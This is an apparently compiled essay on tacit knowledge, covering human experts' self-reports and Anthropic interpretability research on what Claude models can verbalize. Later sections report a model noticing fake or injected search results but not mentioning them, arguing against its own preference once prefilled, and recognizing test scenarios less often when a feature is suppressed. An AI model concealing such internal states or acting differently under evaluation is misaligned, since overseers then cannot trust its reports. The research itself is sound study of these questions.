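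Reed and colleagues first questioned 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games. Only one, a physics student trying to work out the answer from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was wrong about how catchers use it. The others either credited "experience" or said they watched for the highest point of the flight and believed they were in the right place if it was halfway between them and the thrower. This can't be how they do it, because the angle of gaze rises smoothly through the highest point and gives the catcher no sign of it. Fielders also start running in the right direction before the ball reaches that point.

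In the second experiment, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. Average accuracy reached 98% for one kind but was only 28% for a ball caught at eye level. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down in that case, but anyone who ran in a way that made this happen would miss the ball. The students were just as confident in this answer as in their correct ones, and the skilled players among them did no better than the rest.

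In a third experiment, nine people caught real balls while paying attention to their angle of gaze. After each throw, they chose the best of seven descriptions of how this angle had changed. Reed and colleagues looked at film of the throw that each person had caught closest to eye level. For all nine, the angle had risen throughout, at a slowing rate. One person chose that description, six chose "up and then constant", and two said that their gaze had dropped sharply at the last moment.

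The sample was only nine people, and the six were not far wrong, since the rise does slow down. Reed and colleagues reply that catchers in an earlier experiment controlled the angle accurately even when it was much steeper. That shows their movements responded to the change, but not that they could have noticed it. Better evidence comes from the second experiment and from the two people who reported the opposite of what had just happened to them.

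Even the correct answers may have been worked out by reasoning rather than drawn from the knowledge that guides the catch. Someone who pictures the flight from the side, and assumes that the eyes go up and down with the ball, will correctly describe a ball that lands short. They will also be right about a ball going overhead, because they would obviously end up looking straight up. Their answer will be wrong only for a catch at eye level. Reed and colleagues suspect that people used this kind of reasoning throughout, which would explain why their confidence never varied.

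People may consciously use a cue other than the one the researchers asked about. Reed and colleagues answer that any such cue would have to change in step with the angle of gaze, so people aware of it could easily have worked out the angle. This is plausible, though people often miss easy inferences.

Another objection comes from the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John, who suggested that the rules behind a skill might exist only as the strengths of connections in a network, which nobody could be expected to report. Reed and colleagues accept that the rule for catching is probably stored this way. In 2003 McLeod and a colleague bred a small artificial network by repeated selection, and after about 50 generations it ran so that its angle of gaze rose at a slowing rate, as people's does. The rule was not written anywhere in the network, although an observer can state it in a sentence.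 But people can ordinarily tell whether they are looking up or down, so the people in these experiments failed to report something that can normally be reported.

### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that the value of a self-report depends on when people give it and what they are asked to report. A person multiplying 36 by 24 can say "four sixes are 24, carry the two" as she works. She is voicing thoughts she already has, so she needs no theory about how she multiplies.

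Explaining afterwards is harder for an expert than thinking aloud as she works. She has to remember what she thought, and if someone asks why she did something, she may have to guess at causes she never noticed. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked questions of this kind. The shoppers had presumably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they would not have mentioned it while thinking aloud either, but they would have had less reason to supply a cause.

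Ericsson and Simon's advice makes experts less likely to invent explanations, but thinking aloud captures only what passes through a person's attention. Although Adriaan de Groot's chess players could name the moves they were considering, Simon's account of intuition implies that a player who finds a move by recognition can't tell how it came to mind.

Kahneman and Klein describe a similar division in the skill of firefighting commanders. Klein and his colleagues expected the commanders to compare two possible plans, but the commanders usually thought of only one, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. A commander could describe what he imagined step by step, but he would have much less to say about the patterns that first suggested the plan, which he had learned over more than ten years.

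### When describing a face makes it harder to recognise

Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that putting a memory into words can damage it. They showed people a video of a bank robbery, then had half of them describe the robber in writing while the others did an unrelated writing task. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. The researchers called the effect verbal overshadowing. Others sometimes struggled to repeat it, as Schooler (2014) acknowledged.

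Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, therefore repeated the experiment in many laboratories, using the original video and line-up. Participants watched the 44-second video, and some spent five minutes describing the robber while others listed countries and their capitals. They also worked on a crossword for 20 minutes. Then they looked at eight photographs, including one of the robber, and either chose a face or said he wasn't there.

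The first version of the plan mistakenly had participants describe the robber straight after the video and then do the crossword. In 31 laboratories, describing the robber reduced correct identifications by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). In the corrected version, participants did the crossword first and described the robber just before the line-up. The reduction across 22 laboratories was then 16.3 points (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 20.5), and every laboratory found an effect in the same direction. The new order changed both the delay before the description and the delay after it, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

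The effect is real, but describing the face may have made participants more cautious rather than damaged their memory. When those who had described the robber made an error, they were more likely than the others to say that he was absent and less likely to choose the wrong man. Alogna and colleagues used only line-ups that included the robber. Line-ups without him would help to separate the two explanations, because caution would improve people's answers and a damaged memory would make them worse.

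Descriptions of faces can also be useful to someone else. *Let's talk about faces* reports an experiment in which two people, each with one photograph, talked about the faces to decide whether both photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, about 10% less often than people who could see both photographs. Afterwards, the participants were slightly worse at matching faces by eye, although they may just have been tired.

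This is only indirect evidence about experts. The participants in the robbery experiments were students trying to remember a stranger they had seen for less than a minute, whereas a radiologist has studied thousands of images. The result makes it more plausible that Polanyi's pianist falters when he thinks about his fingers, but it doesn't justify applying the 16-point figure to pianists.

### A formula for a clinician's judgement

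If experts' self-reports are incomplete and sometimes false, an observer might learn more from their decisions alone. Lewis Goldberg took this approach in 1970. Kahneman and Klein describe how 29 clinicians in his study used patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The cases came from a set of 861 patients whose diagnoses were known from other sources.

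Goldberg built a separate formula for each clinician:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{11}x_{11}.$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{11}$ are the patient's scores and $\hat{y}$ is the judgement that the formula predicts. Goldberg used regression to find the weights $b_0$ to $b_{11}$ that best fit the clinician's own judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. He then tested the clinicians and the formulas on new cases, and almost every formula was more accurate than the clinician it modelled.

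Kahneman and Klein think inconsistency is the only plausible explanation for why a formula fitted to a person's judgements can do better than that person, because people often judge the same case differently on different days. Suppose a clinician doubles one score, adds another, and calls the patient with the higher total more disturbed. A patient with scores of 6 and 2 gets 14, and one with scores of 5 and 3 gets 13. If she is distracted and takes 2 points off the first patient's total, she ranks them the wrong way round. A formula fitted to many of her judgements averages out such lapses and ranks the patients correctly every time.

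The improvement was small, however. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated 0.28 with the correct diagnoses, and the formulas correlated 0.31. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried formulas whose weights were random except that each score counted in the right direction. These did about as well as the formulas fitted to clinicians. A formula can therefore match or beat a clinician's accuracy without capturing much that is specific to that clinician.

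A weighted sum of scores can predict a clinician's judgements well without showing how she thinks. She might decide by checking whether one score is high while another is low, and the weighted sum could still predict most of her answers. Psychologists call such a model "paramorphic", meaning that it reproduces a person's judgements but not necessarily the process behind them. To find out whether the model describes her judgements better than she can, researchers would also have to ask her how much weight she gives each score, and test both sets of weights on new judgements.

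### Guidance from what tutors do

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared an observer's account with one that experts had helped to produce. It used excerpts from a collection of online maths lessons with children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Expert teachers, who never spoke to these children, had later written the replies they would have given.

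The researchers who assembled the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed the results into three steps. A tutor should infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a menu of options. Cho and colleagues used these steps as the experts' own account.

For the observer's account, Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the excerpts, with both the novice and the expert replies, to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It wrote eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. In a second version, they limited it to three steps. In a third, they had it write guidance without seeing any excerpts.

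Cho and colleagues then recruited adults who had never tutored maths and randomly assigned them to five groups. All five groups saw three example lessons with expert replies, and four also received guidance. Each person replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted the novice's average from the expert's score for the same mistake.

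| Guidance | Novices | Experts' lead over novices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without excerpts | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from excerpts, three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, from excerpts, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices given GPT-4o's eight steps scored 0.52 points higher than those given the interview steps, a statistically significant difference. They scored about the same as the experts on this measure, although the margin of error is too wide to show that they were equal. Most of their advantage over the interview group came from caring, where they scored 0.82 points higher. The two novice groups did not differ significantly in usefulness.

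Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. But experts can easily say that a tutor should praise a child's effort, and these experts apparently did, since "Encourage the student" was one of the options in the interview steps. GPT-4o made it a separate instruction near the top of the list and told tutors to begin their reply with it. The guidance GPT-4o wrote without excerpts also had two steps about caring, but they were vaguer and came at the end. Cho and colleagues suspect that this is why it worked less well. About 60% of replies from novices with the eight steps began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% from novices with the guidance written without excerpts. The interview steps look more like a scheme for classifying replies than instructions for a beginner, so the experiment may have compared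 two ways of writing advice as much as two sources of it.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4o, which graded the replies, had also written the winning guidance. Cho and colleagues checked its scores against those of eight people with tutoring experience, who rated 40 replies between them. The rankings agreed well for caring, with a correlation of 0.79, and less well for usefulness, at 0.54. Grok, a model from another company, also graded the replies and produced a similar pattern, which makes simple favouritism less likely. No child received any of the replies, so the experiment measured only how good they looked to the graders.

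A companion study gives more reason to doubt that the scores measure expertise. GPT-4o wrote replies to the children's mistakes, with and without guidance. This time the overall score also included how human a reply sounded. The experts' replies scored only about 0.04 points above GPT-4o's unguided replies, and 0.68 below those it wrote with its eight steps. Either the model was already almost as good as an expert at this task, or the scores did not capture some of what makes experts good.

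Cho and colleagues also tried general tutoring tips from two college websites, and found no significant difference in overall quality from the guidance based on excerpts. The guidance based on excerpts did lead to more useful replies, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so the excerpts seem to have contributed something specific to maths. But when the researchers repeated the companion study with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guidance based on the experts' replies was not significantly better than guidance the models had written without those replies, possibly because these models could already describe what good tutors do.

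The experiment is good evidence that a language model can write advice that helps beginners produce better-looking replies. It reveals little about how the experts reasoned, because GPT-4o saw only their finished replies. Two teachers may both write "Good try", one because she thinks the child is discouraged and the other out of habit. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the eight steps predict what a particular expert will say next, or whether the steps and the expert fail on the same cases. Biederman and Shiffrar did make the second comparison for their chick-sexing rule.

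## What language models can say about their own processing

Psychologists can rarely compare what experts say about a skill with what happens in their brains while they use it. Researchers can ask a language model how it did a task and also trace the computation that produced its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this for addition in 2025, and the model's explanation didn't match the computation.

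### Adding one way and explaining another

The model adds two numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, and another works out the last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, the first path might narrow the answer to between 88 and 97, while the second gives a last digit of 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Only 95 fits both. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

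Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, conclude that what the model says "has little to do with how it actually attained the result". They compare it to people who invent explanations of their own mental processes, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did when they explained why Tide was the detergent they had named. The model has presumably read many explanations of carrying in addition, but it learned to add by getting sums right. Nothing in that training would have required its explanations to match its method.

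The question "How did you add those?" is ambiguous, though. The person asking may want a method they can follow, and carrying is a good answer to that. The finding also concerns only one kind of task. To learn what else a model can or can't report, researchers need a way to tell which of its internal states can affect what it says.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for activations that a model is ready to put into words, working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They considered an activation ready if increasing it would tend to make the model say a particular word, immediately or later.

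They start with the activations at one layer and one token. They calculate how a tiny change in each number would alter the activations in the last layer, both at that token and at every later one. The table of all these effects is a Jacobian, which gives the method its name, the Jacobian lens. They calculate it for a thousand passages of text and take the average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

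Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list in the last layer at the same or a later token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and passages.

Averaging over many passages separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one passage. In a passage with the question of how many legs a spider has, an activation that represents a spider will make the word "eight" more likely. In most other passages it won't, but it will often make "spider" more likely. The average therefore weakens the link with "eight" and keeps the link with "spider".

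To read a particular list of activations $\mathbf{h}$, the researchers compute

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h})\big).$$

Multiplying by $J_\ell$ converts the activations into the form they would typically take in the last layer. After rescaling (norm), $W_U$, the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

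For example, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The readout during the count included "halfway" and "done", two words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

Researchers compute such a readout from the model's activations, so it describes the model from the outside. But because it describes what the model is disposed to say, it also indicates what a self-report could draw on.

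### Defining the J-space

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in activation space. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could reproduce any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to the points that can be reached by adding positive amounts of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, and the remainder is whatever is left over.

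In a model with two numbers in its activations and three words in its vocabulary, the direction for "cat" might be (1, 0) and the direction for "dog" (0, 1), with "pet" halfway between them. If only one word is allowed at a time, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The activation (4, 1) is not on any of them. Its J-space component is the nearest point that is, (4, 0) on the ray for "cat", and the remainder is (0, 1).

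In the real model, the J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and mainly show the next word in the last few. The researchers focus on the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the way through.

Around 25 token directions are typically active at once, but many belong to the same idea. After the model reads "shark", the readout also contains "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer.

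### Editing what the model reports

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the readout. When they replaced the activity along the "Soccer" direction with equal activity along the "Rugby" direction, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

That result follows partly from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. A second test used concept vectors found without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

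Swapping the J-space components of two concepts put the target word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 5%, and swapping the original lens directions did so in 88%. When the researchers swapped the remainders again while holding the relevant part of the J-space fixed, so that the concept couldn't re-enter it in later layers, the effect fell to zero.

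The 59% and 5% figures don't reflect the two parts' natural sizes, because the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. The J-space component has 6.5% of the variance, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and they had to enlarge it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The result shows that changes along J-space directions are much more effective at altering a report than other changes of the same size, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes when nobody intervenes. The test with the J-space held fixed is better evidence that reports depend on it.

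The researchers also told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. While it read the question, they added activity along a direction such as the one for "lightning". In most trials it correctly named the implanted concept. But they had written the beginning of its answer, including the claim that it had detected a thought. When they implanted nothing, its most likely answer was "elephant". The experiment therefore tests whether the model can name an implanted thought, not whether it can detect one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, exaggerates when it claims that Claude will tell anyone who asks what is in its J-space.

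### Intermediate steps in the J-space

The lens finds words a model is ready to output, but the same internal activity also matters for reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appears in the lens's readout, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

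The researchers repeated this with 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. They again found a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space components changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainders. With the J-space held fixed, swapping the remainders worked in only 6%. The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee this result, because it concerns words the model might say, and here the model uses a concept without saying it.

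In a longer example, the model had to complete "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =". The numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the readout in that order, at successively later layers. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. The later steps therefore applied the correct operations to whichever number was present.

In the first addition, by contrast, the result, 21, appeared in the J-space already worked out, and swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model does this addition outside the J-space. That suggests an explanation for the 2025 finding. A model may have the result of an addition in a form it can report, but not the paths that produced it, so when someone asks for its method, it can only give a plausible one. But the two studies used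 different models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### Breaking lines without a reportable count

Some texts have line breaks after roughly the same number of characters. To continue such a text, a language model has to track the length of the current line. This is harder for a model than for a person at a keyboard, because the model receives tokens instead of letters and has to add up their lengths.

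Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 11 such passages with three different tasks. It had to continue the passage, say how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number. They checked whether number words appeared in the readout. Then they edited the J-space by swapping the directions for 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69. One passage gave these results:

| Task | Number words in the readout | Model's response | Response after the edit |
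|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Unchanged |
| Say how many characters there are | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, so it must have had information about line length each time. That information was in the J-space only when the model had to report the number or use it for something unusual. The third task is useful because the model never outputs the number, yet number words appeared at more positions than when it did output the number.

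On its own, the edit is weak evidence that line breaking doesn't depend on the J-space. The edit swaps activity along some directions for activity along others, so if there is almost no activity along any of them, it changes almost nothing. Given the absence of a count, the line break was therefore almost certain to stay the same.

A similar experiment with languages avoids this problem. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. When they replaced it with "French", the model identified the passage as French. Asked for the word for "hello" in the language of the passage, it answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. The J-space contained the relevant information, but the model didn't rely on it to continue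 the passage.

Another possible objection is that the lens missed a count that was in a reportable form during line breaking. The lens has trouble with numbers. In a separate experiment on facts about small numbers, all 48 swaps at normal strength failed to produce the expected answer. But the lens found number words in the line-breaking passages when the question required them, so the model must at least represent the count differently in the two cases.

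The source of the reported number is unclear. The model may copy the count it uses for line breaks into the J-space, or it may count separately when asked. Researchers could test this by altering the hidden count and checking whether the reported number changes with the line break. If the model copies the count, then the hidden count is less cut off than the subdoxastic states Stich described, because a question is enough to make it available.

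The count is also unreliable when the model has to hold it silently. At the end of one 40-character line, the readout contained "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". In another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the leading number in the readout matched the true width 14% to 56% of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction.

### A description of the hidden count

In 2025, Wes Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. They found that the activations for different counts lie along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. On this curve, the activations for 40 characters are closer to those for 41 than to those for 60. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

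The model also has a curve for the line width. Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the model can estimate how many characters are left before the line is full. It then has to compare this estimate with the length of the next word.

The model represents the two quantities in directions roughly at right angles to each other, which makes the comparison easy. Let $r$ be the number of characters left and $n$ the number that the next word needs, including the space before it. If the activation is the point $(r, n)$, a single weighted sum is enough to decide:

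$$-1\cdot r + 1\cdot n > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{start a new line}.$$

Suppose the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 46, so $r = 4$. The word "the" takes 4 characters with its space, so it fits exactly. The word "house" takes 6, which is 2 too many, so the model should start a new line.

The researchers could therefore describe in some detail a process that the model carries out, even though the model doesn't have the count in a form it can readily report. A process can be described well from the outside even if it is missing from the J-space. Similarly, the ball players follow a rule about the angle of gaze that psychologists can state but the players can't.

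Many smaller parts of the model's processing are like this too. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested which of a sparse autoencoder's features lay in the J-space. At most about 15% of the features in any layer passed, excluding those that simply trigger the next word. The features that failed included ones for the loop variable in a program that counts down, the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and section headings in scientific papers. The model would rarely need to mention any of these while reading, but they can all be described in ordinary words.

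The lens can also improve on an observer's label. Gurnee and colleagues think one feature responds to text that the model takes to be fabricated, because its readout contained "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". An observer might have called it "technical writing", since it was most active on passages about subjects such as neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and a measurement of the expansion of the universe. When they suppressed the feature during an artificial test of the model's ethics, the number of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. This supports their label and shows that a model can be disposed to use words for a feature that an observer studying only the feature's inputs would miss.

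### Tasks without the J-space

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed most of its contents. At each token they found the ten most active token directions and removed the activity along them, over a range of layers. They spared words the model was already likely to say next, so as not to prevent it from answering. They tried this on 14 tasks, with these results under the heaviest suppression:

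| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss | Multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Worse than the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 without suppression | Decoding a cipher that shifts each letter, completing analogies, summarizing, trivia questions, multi-step reasoning, translating, writing sonnets |
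| Much smaller loss than when answering directly | Maths word problems with the steps written out |
| Larger loss than when writing out the steps | The same maths problems answered directly |

The maths results suggest that a model can use its own written text in place of the J-space. If it has written down "21", it can read the number back instead of holding it internally.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the other results as a division between automatic tasks, which don't need the J-space, and flexible ones, which do. The tasks also differ in whether the model has to produce an answer of its own. It does in the seven tasks where its performance fell most, but in the five it could still do, it only has to choose or judge something, or copy words from a passage. This might explain why it could still answer multiple-choice questions but not trivia questions, although both test knowledge of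 facts.

Suppression changed the model's predictions of the next word much less on ordinary text than on multi-step questions, and the model still wrote fluently. Errors tended to occur where a prediction depended on working out something about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind the name of a species. The division between flexible and automatic tasks therefore probably reflects a real difference, though these 14 tasks don't establish exactly where it lies.

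Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that researchers could define a language model's "automatic" tasks as those that don't need it. That definition would be clear, but the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be circular. To test that claim, researchers would need another measure of automaticity, such as how often a task appeared in training.

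### Reportable but not reported

A model can have something in its J-space without mentioning it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results. The readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but the model's reply did not mention the results. In another test, researchers identified which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then began its answer with the other one. The word "BUT" became prominent in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that other option. These cases resemble keeping a trade secret more than riding a bicycle, because the words were available and the models didn't use them.

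The contents of the J-space can also differ from what the rest of the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the readout, but a separate measure of the programming language, based on activity outside the J-space, hardly moved. Across this and three similar tests, telling the model to imagine a property shifted the separate measure by no more than about one standard deviation, while examples that really had the property shifted it by three to six.

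The opposite also happened, with the model using a tense without being ready to output the word for it. A sentence that really was in the past tense shifted the measure for tense by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the readout.

In the Python example, the model was only following an instruction to imagine something, so it didn't give a false report. But the result shows that the J-space can contain "Python" while most of the relevant activity still represents JavaScript. A report could therefore describe the J-space accurately and still be a poor guide to the rest of the processing. The addition example shows that a model can also give a wrong account when the relevant process is outside the J-space.

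### Limits of the lens

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one, so it appears in the readout as "black", and a person has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version with about 12,700 whole words, which showed "blackmail" directly. But that version sometimes showed the final answer in early layers, where the intermediate steps should have been, and someone still has to choose the words in advance.

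This seriously limits any search for states that have no name. If the lens produces no clear word for an activation, the model may be unable to report that activation, or may need a phrase to do so. A concept that no language has a word for could not be named in the readout, even if the model could explain it in a paragraph. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts, and don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content that people fail to recognize. The Gemma features without a visible pattern present the same difficulty.

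The lens is also approximate, because it replaces everything the later layers do with one average calculation. This works less well the further a layer is from the output. The lens may therefore find no clear content in the first third of the model either because there is none or because the approximation is too poor there.

The main results all come from Claude models and from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes them. Anthropic has released code for the method and a public demonstration on models whose weights anyone can download. There has been at least one independent check. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on such a model in an invited piece in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). This makes it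 less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude.

### Comparisons with the human mind

Gurnee and colleagues took their central idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialized systems that work separately and without awareness, and people become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these systems, including those for speech. They compare the J-space to such a workspace but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

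Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of this theory, call the study a landmark in their commentary. They are particularly struck that researchers can replace one item in the J-space with another and watch the model's reasoning change, which they describe as a dream for neuroscientists. They also see a parallel with how people become able to report information they had been using automatically, such as the number of characters in a line.

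Dehaene and Naccache at first doubted that information enters the J-space in the sudden, all-or-nothing way it enters human awareness. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the inputs for two countries in different proportions. The early layers followed the mixture, while the later ones settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a partial answer, but note that the model has no body or lasting memory of its past, and that information passes through its layers in one direction, whereas the brain's workspace depends on loops. They were invited to comment and had exchanged ideas with one of the researchers during the study, so their view is informed but not entirely independent.

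*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and objects to the focus on what a model can verbalize. That objection is fair if the J-space is meant to reveal experience, because a method that looks only for states linked to words would miss any experience without words. It matters less for questions about self-report, which concern the link between a model's states and words.

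A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *a global workspace in language models* welcomes the lens as a new way to find meaningful directions but denies that the study has found separate channels for conscious-like and unconscious-like information. The objection is right about the geometry. Combinations of the token directions can make up any activation, and the J-space uses the same neurons as everything else. Only the limit on how many directions may be active at once sets it apart, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. But two kinds of information can share the same neurons and still have different effects. For example, the "Spanish" in the J-space changed what the model said about the passage but not the language it wrote in.

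## Passing on a skill without describing it

People can pass on a skill without describing it. Children learn grammar from parents who couldn't state most of its rules, and a company can copy a chess network onto a thousand computers without knowing how the network finds its moves. A skill can reach a learner by at least four routes that don't depend on explanation, though real teaching usually combines several of them with a lot of talk.

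| Route | What it requires | What the learner ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Working beside a master | Shared time and materials, and a master who corrects mistakes | Part of the master's skill, with habits that neither of them may have noticed |
| Practice on examples with feedback | Many examples with known answers | A way of telling the examples apart, which may not be the expert's way |
| Imitation of outputs | A record of what the skilled person or machine did | Similar behaviour, possibly produced by other means |
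| Copying the internal state | Access to a network's weights or activations | The same skill or part of it, along with whatever else the state contains |

Only machines can use the last route. Nobody can copy the connections in a grandmaster's brain, so people have to rebuild a skill from what they can see of it.

### Working beside a master

Polanyi argued in *Personal Knowledge* that an art that nobody can specify in detail can be passed on only by example, from master to apprentice. The apprentice watches and imitates, and has to trust the master's way of working before he sees the reasons for it. Polanyi thought the apprentice unconsciously picks up rules this way, including some that the master doesn't know he follows. In Hungary, Polanyi had watched a newly imported machine for blowing light bulbs fail for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in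 Germany.

Harry Collins studied a better documented case in the early 1970s. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new type of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists and found that none had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all been in contact with someone from a laboratory that already had a working one. Information from a go-between who had never built the laser didn't help, and even direct contact did not guarantee success.

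Some of the gaps in the written accounts were deliberate, because the laboratories were competing. Others were unintentional. A scientist who copied a working laser by eye would make the lead short enough without knowing that its length mattered, and would have no reason to mention it.

The laser study shows that the written instructions left things out, but not that every possible set of instructions would have failed. It also covered only a few laboratories and did not control which ones had contact with others. The well-connected laboratories might have succeeded partly because they had better engineers.

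### Practice with feedback

Apprenticeship combines demonstration, correction, conversation and shared equipment, so it is hard to tell which of these the apprentice learns from. Perceptual training isolates one of them. The learner sees an image, makes a decision, finds out at once whether it was right, and goes on to the next.

A skill can be passed on without words. In 2015 Richard Levenson and colleagues showed pigeons magnified images of breast tissue, some of it cancerous, and rewarded them with food for pecking the correct button. The birds started at chance and reached about 85% correct within roughly two weeks. They did nearly as well on new slides. With mammograms of suspicious masses, however, they learned the training images but fell back to about chance on new ones. High scores on familiar images may therefore reflect memory, so only new images can show whether the learner has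 the skill.

People have passed that test with chest X-rays. Sha, Toh and colleagues trained novices over four sessions to pick which of two X-rays contained a tumour and point to it. One group saw 30 images six times, and the other saw 60 images three times. Both groups improved by similar amounts on new X-rays. Little of the improvement carried over when the novices saw only the tumour cut out of its surroundings, or only the surroundings. They had apparently learned how a tumour looks against the tissue next to it, though nobody had told them to compare the two.

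Part of what such training teaches can be superficial. In 2000 Paul Sowden and colleagues trained people for four days to find specks of calcium in 60 mammograms. On the fifth day the researchers swapped light and dark in the same images. The trainees did worse than on the fourth day but still better than on the first.

Practice can also teach a skill at least as well as a lecture. In a randomised trial, medical students learned to recognise five conditions of the optic nerve from either a video lecture or a program that gave them short classification tasks. The program chose each new task based on how accurately and quickly the student had answered earlier ones. The students who practised remained more accurate, with an effect size of 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who practised would do better than about 67% of those who watched the lecture.

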